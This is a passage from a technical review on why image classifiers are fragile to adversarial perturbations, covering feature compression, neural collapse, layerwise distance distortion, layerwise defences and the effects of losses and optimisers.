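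The map from x to its first coordinate and the map from x to the sum of its coordinates divided by √3072 both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The classifiers differ only in the lead, which is 1 for the first and 55 for the second. The first classifier ignores 3,071 coordinates, which shrinks the distance between the classes from 111 to 2. This contraction between classes brings the boundary closer to an image, whereas contraction within a class protects it.

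In *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Gao, Lu and colleagues argue that trained networks resemble the first classifier. Their simplest theorem considers d training points, each with d random coordinates and its own label. Each point is then about √(2d) from its nearest neighbor, so a nearest-neighbor classifier tolerates perturbations of about half that distance, or 39 when d = 3,072. The theorem assumes that the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and its proof treats the network as linear.

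The network is fragile because the weights for a class must give a score of 0 at each of the d − 1 other points. The weights must therefore be perpendicular to all those points, which leaves only one possible direction in d dimensions. A typical point has a length of about √d but extends only about 1 along that direction, and the rest of it doesn't affect the score. An attacker can therefore flip the label with a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. The network's robustness is about 1/√d of the best possible, which is under 2% for 3,072 dimensions.

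Cross-entropy doesn't require zeros, only that the correct score be the highest. Gao and colleagues extend the idea to weights that don't meet the zero condition, and to two classes with exponentially many points in total. Their argument is less exact for non-linear networks. They compare the straight path from an image to the nearest image of another class with the path that follows the network's gradient. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, the correct score's lead changes much faster along the gradient path, so an attack along it can be much shorter. This argument requires the gradient to have a similar size along both paths. Gao and colleagues attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size, so their explanation is a direct alternative to the argument from small derivatives.

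The evidence from trained networks varies in strength. For linear networks with 12 inputs, the predicted robustness was 0.33 of the optimum on average, and the trained networks reached 0.36. For handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues covered part of each of five 7s until the network classified it as a 1, and treated half the distance between the original and altered images as the best possible robustness. The smallest successful attacks they found were 25% to 82% of that half-distance, far above 1/√784 ≈ 4%.

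On ImageNet, Gao and colleagues compared four photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds, and the attacks needed only 6% to 8% of the standard. But the four perturbations had almost identical lengths, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that the attack's step size determined them. The pixel distance to the nearest hound photograph is also a poor measure of how much a springer must change before a person sees a hound. These tests don't fully support the title's claim of a "root cause", and Gao and colleagues say that the theory still needs extending to more general data, architectures and training.

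The choice of norm also matters. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, both classifiers in the example fail once ε exceeds 1, so the one that uses a single coordinate is no less robust. The gap in robustness wouldn't disappear this way in the theorems, where the network uses a direction that mixes all the coordinates. Still, a classifier that is less robust in Euclidean distance isn't necessarily less robust in the maximum norm.

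The idea goes back to *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), which considers a classifier that reduces N inputs to M numbers by a random linear map before it decides. The reduction multiplies the size of the perturbation needed to reach another class by about √(M/N), but barely changes the tolerance for random noise. For a handwritten digit reduced from 784 pixels to 10 numbers, the factor is 0.11. This would explain how a network can cope with heavy noise and still fail under a small, well-chosen perturbation.

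The result here depends in large part on the map being random. The classifier that adds up all the coordinates also reduces 3,072 numbers to one, and it is the most robust classifier possible. Robustness depends on whether the retained directions line up with the difference between the classes, and a trained network's directions aren't random.

Compression can also cause stretching. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies weight matrices in which a few directions or neurons dominate. If a matrix's squared stretch factors add up to 100, then 100 equal factors would each be 1, but four equal non-zero factors would each be 5. For the same overall size of the weights, a matrix that discards most directions can therefore amplify the remaining ones far more. This helps explain how a network can shrink most differences between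 images and still react strongly to a few. The effect on the whole network depends on the layers lining up, because the next layer can discard a direction that the previous one amplified.

### Networks that ignore too much

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) examines **invariance-based adversarial examples**, in which an image is changed so that a person would give it a new label, but the network's output stays the same. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, where the network's prediction changes although a person would keep the old label.

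To find such images, they built a network that can run backwards, so that every output vector corresponds to exactly one input. The outputs are the class scores and a much longer list of numbers that play no part in the prediction. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the scores of the first. This worked for almost any pair of images, in a network with a 29.5% error rate on ImageNet, slightly better than the ResNet18 they compared it with. A gradient-based version of the attack also succeeded against a conventional ResNet152.

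Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for making the scores informative about the label but not for using all the evidence in the image. To test this, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the class. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on the training set. When they removed the pixel at test time, the ResNet's error rate rose to 73.8%. A modified loss that discouraged class information in the unused outputs reduced the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%.

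These results show that contraction causes a different failure from instability under small perturbations. The invariance-based images differ greatly from the originals, but the network's output doesn't change when it should. The two failures can still share a cause. A network that relies on one pixel ignores the digit, and an attacker presumably needs to change little more than that pixel to change the output.

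The invertible network also shows that distances needn't be lost in the hidden layers. It kept every detail of the image, and the distances collapsed only at the final step, when the network discarded some of its outputs. A separate classifier trained on those discarded outputs did better than the original one.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, whereas the explanations so far attribute it to the network. They argue that images contain **non-robust features**, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network for accuracy encourages it to use them.

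In their main test, they perturbed images until a network assigned them a chosen target class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the new dataset is full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new network trained on it does well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must contain features that help identify real cats. They also built a dataset meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it gave a network some robustness.

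If this is right, pixel distance is a doubtful standard for judging whether a representation is accurate. Two images that are very close in pixels may differ in a pattern that helps predict the label, and training rewards a network for enlarging that difference. Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between the human notion of robustness and the geometry of the data. Their view is compatible with well-separated classes. A robust classifier can exist for the same images, but training for accuracy does not favor it.

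Gao and colleagues instead attribute the vulnerability to how the classifier uses the features. In the example with 3,072 coordinates, the first coordinate looks like a non-robust feature because it is predictive and easy to reverse. But it is also part of the sum, which is as robust as any feature can be. Removing it from the data would be a mistake, because the vulnerability comes from the classifier using it alone.

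*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the test itself, questioning whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are, since a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone. According to Gao and colleagues, the paper also shows that networks trained on the supposedly robust dataset remain highly fragile under stronger attacks.

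*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial images that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which don't use such features directly and come from blind spots in one set of trained weights. Restoring distances by flattening the map around a bug should not reduce accuracy, but flattening it along a non-robust feature removes predictive information that the network was using.

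## Which layers distort distances most, and where attacks take hold

The explanations in the previous section mostly treat the hidden layers as a single map from the photograph to the penultimate layer. But each layer applies its own map, and a distance can shrink in one layer and grow again in the next. To find where the distortion happens, researchers have compared representations layer by layer, first on clean images and then on attacked ones.

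### A constant factor per layer

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, score each layer with a quantity they call separation fuzziness. Let $SS_w$ be the matrix describing how images spread around their class averages, and $SS_b$ the matrix describing how the class averages spread around the overall average. Then

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\big(SS_w\, SS_b^{+}\big),$$

where $SS_b^{+}$ inverts $SS_b$ along the directions in which the class averages differ and ignores all other directions. For the four points 0, 1, 3 and 4 from the first section, the variance within classes is 0.25 and the variance between them is 2.25, so D is about 0.11. A low D means tight, well-separated classes.

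He and Su trained feedforward ReLU networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They continued into the terminal phase of training and computed D for the training images at every layer. Each layer multiplied D by roughly the same factor ρ:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0.$$

The correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was −0.997 or stronger in all nine combinations of depth and optimiser. In the 20-layer network trained with Adam, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. By the last hidden layer it had fallen to about 2% of its value for the raw images.

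This regularity comes from training. In an untrained network, D can rise from layer to layer. The bottom layers learn to reduce it first, and the top layers do so later. The pattern appears before neural collapse. In a 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs, it began to show around epoch 100.

The law also held in two older convolutional designs, AlexNet and VGG. In residual networks it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It no longer held when He and Su removed batch normalisation, and it doesn't seem to hold for the language model BERT. He and Su offer no mechanism for the law, and they call finding one perhaps the most pressing question.

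*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) proves a similar result for deep linear networks, where classes also tighten at a geometric rate. He and Su point out that linear maps leave D roughly unchanged, so the activation functions must be what reduces it. The two results are compatible because the linear-network proof uses a metric that counts spread in every direction, while D ignores spread along directions in which the class averages agree. A linear layer can shrink that spread, which lowers the first metric without changing D.

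With ten classes, D takes account of at most nine directions. A layer could stretch any other direction a hundredfold without changing D, and an attacker might be able to use that direction. When He and Su say their law makes networks more robust, they mean robust to small changes in the weights, not in the image. They prove that the network's overall reduction in D is least sensitive to small changes in the weights when every layer reduces D by the same factor.

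### Do the early layers do most of the shrinking?

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) seems to conflict with the idea that all layers contribute equally. The researchers trained a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five image datasets and examined every layer. Variability within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, and they conclude that almost all of the reduction happens in those shallower layers. The angles between class averages, however, kept moving towards the equal angles of the simplex through the full depth of the network.

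Different measures can't explain the disagreement between these two results, because Parker and colleagues' variability measure is He and Su's D divided by the number of classes. Part of the disagreement may only be in how the results are described, because if D shrinks by a constant factor per layer, most of its absolute drop still happens near the start. With ρ = 0.818, the first ten of 19 hidden layers account for about 89% of the total drop. But such a decline never levels off on a logarithmic scale, so there is probably a real difference as well.

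One possible reason is that the datasets were easy for the networks. Assigning each training image to the nearest class average in a shallower layer gave the same answer as the whole network on handwritten digits and house numbers, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, this happened only in the final layers. He and Su likewise found that their 20-layer networks ended with a higher D on Fashion-MNIST than their 8-layer networks, so the extra layers did not help.

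The loss may matter too. Parker and colleagues trained with squared error, partly because it produces stronger collapse than cross-entropy, so their results are only indirect evidence about cross-entropy networks. CIFAR-100 was an exception to the main finding, because the variability within its classes did not fall significantly during training.

The earlier paper *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) scored layers with another measure that rewards tight classes and large gaps between them. On handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, the classes became more separate with every layer. On CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify, the first layers left the score unchanged or briefly made it worse. Networks trained on handwritten digits without any labels also separated the digits steadily over tens of layers, so some of the separation in a classifier may come from the structure of the images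 and not from the loss.

### Four quantities that can change separately

Researchers use several quantities to judge whether a layer "separates" or "collapses" the classes, and any one of them can change while the others stay fixed. Suppose a layer receives images of cats, dogs and trucks as points in a plane, with class averages at (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, −2). Each class has two images, one a unit to the left of its average and the other a unit to the right. The table shows what five possible layers do to these six images.

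| What the layer does | Variance within classes | Variance ratio D | Angle between cats and dogs | Largest stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.17 | 143° | 1 |
| Multiplies everything by 10 | 100 | 0.17 | 143° | 10 |
| Multiplies the second coordinate by √3 | 1 | 0.17 | 120° | 1.7 |
| Moves each image halfway to its class average | 0.25 | 0.04 | 143° | at least 1.25 |
| Adds sin(2πx₁) to the first coordinate | 1 | 0.17 | 143° | 7.3 |

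The angles are measured between class averages, from the overall average. Multiplying the second coordinate by √3 puts the three averages at the corners of a perfect simplex, although no class becomes tighter in any sense. As in the earlier example on a line, the sine wave moves none of the images but makes the layer steep at every one of them.

This is why a shallow layer can cause most of the change in the variance ratio while a deep one causes most of the change in the angles. It also means that neither measurement shows where the network becomes sensitive to small perturbations, which depends on the quantity in the last column.

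### Local stretching grows with depth

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also computed the volume element at the output of each of their ResNet-34's four blocks. Along a line that blends a photograph of a car into one of a dog, the contrast between the largest and smallest values was weakest at the first block and strongest at the last.

A small network with three hidden layers of eight neurons, trained to separate the two sides of a sine curve, behaved the same way. Most of the learning happened in the first layer, and the later layers increased the contrast between the boundary and its surroundings.

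Each measurement starts from the image, so each block's figure includes the effect of all the blocks before it. If every block doubled the contrast, the four figures would be 2, 4, 8 and 16, even though all the blocks contributed equally. The result therefore shows that the map as a whole becomes more uneven with depth, but not that the last block is the most uneven.

An attacker's perturbation can compound in the same way. *DeepDefense* (2025) includes a lemma that bounds its growth by the product of the layers' largest stretch factors. Twenty layers, each with a factor of 1.2, could enlarge a perturbation up to about 38 times.

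Keeping every layer's weights small may not prevent this growth. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth, even if no layer's weight matrix stretches any distance.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.1a + 0.9b, and the training images vary in a, with a standard deviation of 1, but hardly at all in b. The neuron's output then has a standard deviation of 0.1. Batch normalisation divides by 0.1, which gives a + 9b, plus a constant. This restores the variation in a to its original size, but it also multiplies any change the attacker makes to b by nine. The effect wouldn't be visible on the training images, because b barely varies in them.

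The theorem concerns the worst case, so a trained network's Lipschitz constant doesn't necessarily explode. But it weakens any argument that a network must be stable because each of its layers is. He and Su also needed batch normalisation to get layers that contribute equally to separating the classes, so a network can separate its training classes steadily from layer to layer and still be unstable in directions in which the training images don't vary.

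### The loss leaves its mark near the output

If cross-entropy is responsible for the distortion, networks trained with other losses should have different representations. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses or variants of cross-entropy, then compared the networks block by block.

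Their measure, centred kernel alignment, uses a matrix for each network that records the similarity between its representations of every pair of images. The measure is the cosine between the two networks' matrices. Rotating one network's representations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the result. Of the measures in this section, it comes closest to comparing two distance matrices while ignoring their overall scale.

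The similarity pattern was almost the same for every loss through most of the network, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about the thirteenth block. The share of neurons with non-zero output was also broadly similar across losses in the first three of the network's four stages, then differed widely. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of activations were non-zero in the cross-entropy networks, compared with less than 25% for squared error and two other losses.

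Kornblith and colleagues also measured class separation in the penultimate layer as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average over all pairs. Fully collapsed classes would score 1. Of the nine losses, cross-entropy scored lowest, at 0.349, and squared error scored highest, at 0.845. Plain cross-entropy therefore distorted the arrangement of the classes least in this comparison. That fits poorly with the idea that cross-entropy is unusually destructive, though the alternatives were all classification losses too.

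For the same reason, the early layers may distort the distances between images considerably, but in much the same way under all nine losses, since the networks share the same labels and architecture. Similarity patterns at the images also don't show how steeply a layer's output changes between them. For example, the sine-wave layer in the table would have scored a perfect 1 against the layer that does nothing.

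### Leaping between clusters

The results so far come from clean images. Su and colleagues, whose attacks destroyed the simplex in the penultimate layer, also tested random noise with a standard deviation of 0.031 per pixel. The noise moved a typical image at least as far in Euclidean distance as the attacks could, yet the noisy training images collapsed almost identically to the clean ones. The collapsed classes are therefore stable in most directions, and attacks succeed by finding the few directions in which they are unstable.

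Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them. Each group's average pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean average for that label. The two differed by only roughly 11 degrees, whereas two class averages are about 96 degrees apart. Su and colleagues call this **cluster leaping**, because the images move to another class's cluster rather than scattering between clusters. This happened even though the attack only tried to raise the loss on the correct label and did not target a particular wrong class.

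The gradient of cross-entropy may explain this. When an attacker raises the loss, the gradient pushes the representation towards each wrong class's weights in proportion to that class's probability. Once the attack has made one wrong class slightly more likely than the others, the push towards it grows, which makes it more likely still. Soon that class accounts for most of the push, which then points from the correct class's weights towards the wrong class's weights. In a collapsed network, this is also the direction from the correct class's average representation to the wrong class's. This explains only the direction of the leap, not why such a small change to the image can cause it.

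The averages of the attacked groups had very different lengths, so they no longer formed a simplex. Even when Su and colleagues steered the images towards chosen classes, the images were more scattered around their new average than the clean images had been around theirs. The results for CIFAR-100 were similar.

### Early layers barely register the attack

Su and colleagues also recorded the representations of attacked images after the first convolutional layer and each of the four residual blocks in the ResNet18, and after each of eight convolutional blocks in the VGG network. On clean images, the variance ratio fell progressively with depth, as He and Su had found. On attacked images, the ratio was about the same as on clean images in the early layers and diverged only in later ones.

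Su and colleagues then built a simple classifier at each depth. It averages the representations of each class's clean training images and gives a new image the label of the nearest average. In the early layers, this classifier correctly labeled about 40% of the attacked images in both the training and test sets, while the full network misclassified all the attacked training images. This advantage disappeared in later layers. They conclude that early layers are more robust, but leave open whether the cause is the amount of variability there or simply a more stable representation.

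The 40% should be compared with the same early classifier's accuracy on clean images, because an attack can't raise a weak classifier's accuracy. Random guessing among ten classes gets 10%, and a classifier that reads only the first few layers is much less accurate than the full network even without an attack.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, turned this observation into a defence. At each block of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the cosine similarity between an image's representation and each class average. Their method has two stages:

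1. Add up the similarities over several blocks and find the class with the highest total. If that total is below a threshold, treat the image as attacked.
2. If the image passes, use the network's ordinary prediction. If it doesn't, let blocks 2, 3 and 4 each vote for their nearest class.

| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ordinary training | 92.03% | 4.91% |
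| ResNet-20, with the layerwise vote | 82.77% | 44.17% |
| ResNet-20, adversarial training | 77.64% | 52.94% |
| ResNet-18, with the layerwise vote | 80.01% | 46.1% |

For the ResNet-20, the threshold flagged about 80% of the attacked images. The network was almost always wrong on the images it missed, so the vote among the three blocks must have been correct on roughly half of the flagged ones. The vote also lowered clean accuracy by about nine points, presumably because the threshold flagged some clean images too, which then went to the weaker classifiers.

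Sun and colleagues' test was too weak to support their claim that the result is evidence of robustness ordinary networks already have. They used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 20 steps and a limit of 0.031 per pixel. That is a reasonable attack on the ordinary network, though it left 4.91% of images correctly classified, far more than Lee and Chandrakasan's PGD attack left on a different ResNet at half the limit. More importantly, the attack followed the loss of the full network and was not designed to fool the three blocks or stay above the threshold, which are the only things that matter once the defence is in place.

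Sun and colleagues also chose the blocks by checking which ones classified attacked images best, and set the threshold by comparing attacked images with clean ones. They say the method uses no prior information about attacks, but both choices depend on such information. A different kind of attack could require different blocks and a different threshold.

### What an attack on the early layers would show

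Any difference between a clean and an attacked image that flips the label must already be present in the first layer's output, because later layers depend on the image only through that output. This holds even with skip connections, which carry only what earlier layers computed. The variance ratio and the nearest-average classifier don't detect this difference in the early layers.

Suppose an early layer outputs two numbers, a and b. The cat average is (1, 0.01) and the dog average is (−1, −0.01), so a classifier that picks the nearest average depends almost entirely on a. The later layers discard a and multiply b by 1,000. If an input sits at the cat average, an attacker targeting the final label can lower b by just over 0.01 and change the network's answer from cat to dog. The early classifier still answers cat.

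This doesn't show how easily the attacker could have changed a. Suppose a is a multiple of some pixel pattern u. If a = u, the attacker would have to change u by more than 1 to fool the early classifier. If a = 50u, a change of just over 0.02 is enough, which is within an attacker's limit of 0.031. In both cases the early classifier has perfect accuracy against the attack on the final label, because changing u doesn't help that attack.

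To tell these cases apart, the attacker has to target the early layer directly. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which proposed a defence based on comparing hidden representations with those of training images, describes one such attack. The attacker finds an image of another class whose first-layer representation is already close to the original's, then perturbs the original until the two match. A simpler attack would be enough against Su and colleagues' classifier. For each wrong class in turn, the attacker would change the pixels to reduce the distance between the image's early representation and that class's average representation.

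*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) used this objective against a defence that also assigned images to the nearest of several target points. Earlier attacks had applied cross-entropy to the distances to those points. Directly minimising the distance to each wrong point reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5%, with changes of 0.031 per pixel. This shows that choosing the nearest average provides no protection by itself, but it doesn't predict the outcome for an early layer, because that defence worked with the output of a complete feature network.

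If the early classifier's accuracy dropped to near zero under such an attack, its 40% would only reflect where the original attack was aimed. If it stayed close to its clean accuracy, the early layers would be better than the late ones at preserving the distances that matter, and the fragility would arise in later layers.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) provides some evidence for the first possibility. When an attack on the full classifier made a dog look like a car, the intermediate layers' representations stayed mostly dog-like, much as in Su and colleagues' experiments. An attack aimed at the early layers fooled those layers but not the middle and late ones. Each depth appears to have its own vulnerable directions. A perturbation that works at one depth usually fails at another, so every layer looks robust except the one under attack.

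Combining the predictions of several layers, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose, could still improve robustness, because one small perturbation would have to cause errors in all of them. But it wouldn't make any single layer's geometry more faithful.

### Can the late layers repair the damage?

*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested where the weakness lies by using adversarial training to retrain only part of a network. Retraining only the early layers greatly reduced the network's vulnerability, while retraining only the late layers did not make it robust. The paper concludes that the vulnerability lies mainly in the early layers. In its account, attacked images produce new patterns of features there, which lead to new patterns of activity in the late layers. Retraining the early layers brings the features of attacked images back into the range of clean ones.

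This seems to contradict what Su and colleagues found, but the example with a and b shows how both can be right. The later layers stretch b by a factor of 1,000, which turns a small difference into a large one. But if the attacker can change b and the final label depends on it, the early layers could stop the change most easily, by not passing b on. If only the late layers are retrained, they may have only poor substitutes for b to work with. Measuring distances therefore shows where a perturbation grows, but not where training can best remove it.

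### Stable features become rarer with depth

Work from 2026 follows the stability of individual features through the network, though for natural image damage and not for attacks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, passed clean and corrupted versions of the same images through a pretrained ResNet18. For each feature z, they divided its change by the change in the image:

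$$\frac{\|z - \hat z\|}{\|x - \hat x\|},$$

where the hats mark the corrupted versions and both norms are normalised. If fog changes an image by 0.4 and a feature by 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. A feature counts as robust if its ratio is below a chosen threshold. Under both Gaussian noise and fog, the share of robust features was high in the shallow layers and shrank progressively in the deeper ones, especially when the threshold was strict.

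This ratio is a rough version of the local Lipschitz constant in one direction for each image, so the result fits the growth in local stretching that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found along lines between images. It also doesn't conflict with the stability of collapsed classes under random noise. A deep feature can change a lot while the whole representation stays closest to its own class's average, and Su and colleagues measured that stability on training images.

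Yang, Shi and colleagues then tested whether the stable features matter to the rest of the network. They ranked the channels of the first stage by their average ratio and set either the more stable or the less stable half to zero. After fitting a new linear classifier on clean images, they compared accuracy on clean and corrupted ones. The gap was smaller when they kept the more stable half, at every depth they tested and across 15 types of corruption. So the stability of the late layers depends partly on what the first stage passes to them, which agrees with the retraining study.

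They caution that results on attacks may not carry over to noise and fog. Results on fog may not carry over to attacks either, because fog is not chosen to exploit the network. A feature that barely reacts to fog may still lie in a direction that an attacker can use, just as the simplex withstood random noise but broke under PGD.

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) adds that shallow layers lose some of the stability they gain early in ordinary training. Their early settings withstand natural corruptions better and have a flatter loss than their settings at convergence. Humayun and colleagues reported that robustness increases late in training, but they studied attacks on whole networks. A network's shallow layers could therefore become less stable under corruptions such as fog while its decision boundaries move away from the images.

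## Which training settings make the distortion stronger or weaker

Most results so far come from image classifiers trained with cross-entropy on fixed labels. Changing one part of this setup at a time helps show which part distorts distances. Researchers who do this usually measure neural collapse, and few also test the networks with adversarial attacks.

### Cross-entropy or classification in general?

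Kornblith and colleagues found that cross-entropy separated the classes less than eight other classification losses did, so the distortion can't be unique to it. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, explain why several losses behave alike. With K classes and a correct class k, cross-entropy is always at least

$$\log\Big(1 + (K-1)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}(z_j - z_k)\Big)\Big),$$

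and it reaches this minimum only when all the wrong scores are equal. With three classes, scores of 2 for the correct class and 1 and −1 for the others give a loss of 0.35. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.24, although the wrong scores have the same sum. Lowering the loss therefore favours equal wrong scores, and this is part of why a collapsed network puts a cat as far from a dog as from a truck.

Label smoothing has the same property, and so does focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Zhou and colleagues prove that every global minimum of the free-features model is a collapsed simplex for all of these losses, as earlier work had proved for squared error. They then trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of the four losses. All four networks collapsed and had nearly identical test accuracy. The losses gave different results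 only in narrower networks or shorter training runs. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy and left robustness to future work.

The losses differ in how quickly they reach collapse. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that label smoothing reaches it faster than plain cross-entropy. The gap can be much larger with squared error. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers on handwritten digits. Under cross-entropy alone, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, although the network had fitted every training image by epoch 10. When Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell below 0.01 by about epoch 310. The average length of the representations fell from about 27 early in training to about 1.

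Squared error trains a network to give every example in a class the same finite scores. Cross-entropy is low for any scores that confidently favor the correct class, and it keeps falling as those scores grow. Contraction within classes therefore seems to come from classification in general, while cross-entropy adds a growing overall scale. If contraction made networks fragile, squared error should make them more fragile than cross-entropy does.

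### Optimiser and weight decay

The optimiser also affects the geometry, even when the loss and the data stay the same. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared six optimisers in about 3,900 training runs, with many settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They found that the geometry depends largely on how the optimiser applies weight decay. Adam uses coupled decay, which adds a multiple of the weights to the gradient before the optimiser processes it. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, uses decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights in a separate step.

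In a collapsed network, the classifier's weights sum to zero over all classes, because they are proportional to the class averages measured from the overall average, and those add up to zero. The cross-entropy gradient doesn't change this sum, since for each image it moves the weights for class c in proportion to $p_c - \mathbf{y}_c$, and these differences add up to zero over the classes. Under plain gradient descent, only weight decay changes the sum, multiplying it by (1 − learning rate × decay) at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the sum falls to about 14% of its initial value after 100 epochs of 391 steps.

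Adam and AdamW divide each entry of the gradient by its typical recent size, which in the extreme case leaves only the sign. Suppose a network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 for a cat image. The gradient with respect to the class scores is −0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for each of the other nine, so its entries add up to zero, but their signs add up to 8. In a simplified model that uses only signs, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum of the classifier's weights across classes settles at a non-zero value under decoupled decay, which makes full collapse impossible. Under coupled decay, the sum can return to zero if the learning rate shrinks suitably.

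The table gives results for a small ResNet on Fashion-MNIST. Misalignment measures how far the classifier's weights are from pointing along the class averages, and zero means perfect alignment. The last two columns come from the run with the lowest misalignment for each optimiser. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and SGDW is SGD with decoupled weight decay.

| Optimiser | Variance ratio, standard settings | Misalignment, standard settings | Variance ratio, best run | Misalignment, best run |
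|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGDW | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

With the right settings, AdamW squeezed the classes as tightly as any other optimiser, but its classifier weights still didn't line up with the class averages. The boundaries lie halfway between the classes only if the two line up, so poor alignment could shrink the margin in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this by attacking the networks. When they varied the mix of the two kinds of weight decay, the geometry changed but validation accuracy barely did. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same difference between Adam and AdamW.

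Collapse was much weaker without weight decay. The variance ratio was still about 0.2 after 2,000 epochs of SGD, compared with about 0.02 after 200 epochs with decay. But too much decay can prevent collapse. In Rupa's experiments with Adam, a decay of 0.0005 left the variance ratio at about 0.03, while values from 0.00001 to 0.0001 brought it below 0.01.

The activation function also mattered. ReLU networks fell below 0.01, while tanh networks, which Beshkov and colleagues used, levelled off between 0.03 and 0.08. Measurements on tanh networks may therefore underestimate how much an ordinary ReLU classifier contracts its classes.

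### Training without labels

Self-supervised training uses no labels, so it can show how much the distortion depends on them. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that Barlow Twins stretched the map near decision boundaries, but they found no clear pattern with SimCLR.

In *Manifold Characteristics That Predict Downstream Task Performance*, van der Merwe, Newman and Barnard (2022) compare training objectives directly and find evidence against the idea that cross-entropy makes representations unstable. They trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five objectives. Three of these used a triplet loss, which moves an image's representation towards that of a matching image and away from that of a non-matching one. They then perturbed test images in small stages, using either random noise of growing strength or 30 PGD steps of 2/255 per pixel, and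 measured how far each representation had moved at each stage.

The table gives the average distance moved for the digits and the unevenness of the movement for CIFAR-10. Unevenness is the average change in distance from one stage to the next, divided by the distance at the later stage. For a single stage, a representation that moves from 10 to 11 units away has an unevenness of 0.09, and one that moves from 10 to 30 has an unevenness of 0.67.

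| Objective | Distance, noise | Distance, PGD | Unevenness, noise | Unevenness, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Cross-entropy and triplet loss | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Triplet loss with labels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| Triplet loss without labels | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| SimCLR | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Cross-entropy representations moved about a third as far as SimCLR's (0.33 against 1.01). Whether the comparison is fair depends on the scale of the representations. Van der Merwe and colleagues call their distances "normalised", but their formula is a plain Euclidean distance and they don't explain the normalisation. If they scaled every representation to length 1, the cross-entropy representations turned by about 19 degrees and SimCLR's by about 61, which is a real difference. Otherwise, the gap could come from length alone,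 because representations a third as long would move a third as far with the same geometry.

Another problem with the PGD results is that each attack raised the loss its network was trained on. SimCLR's loss compares representations, so the attack pushes them apart directly, while the attack on cross-entropy targets the predicted label. If the classes are close together, a small movement can also be enough to flip a label, and the distances don't show how many labels flipped.

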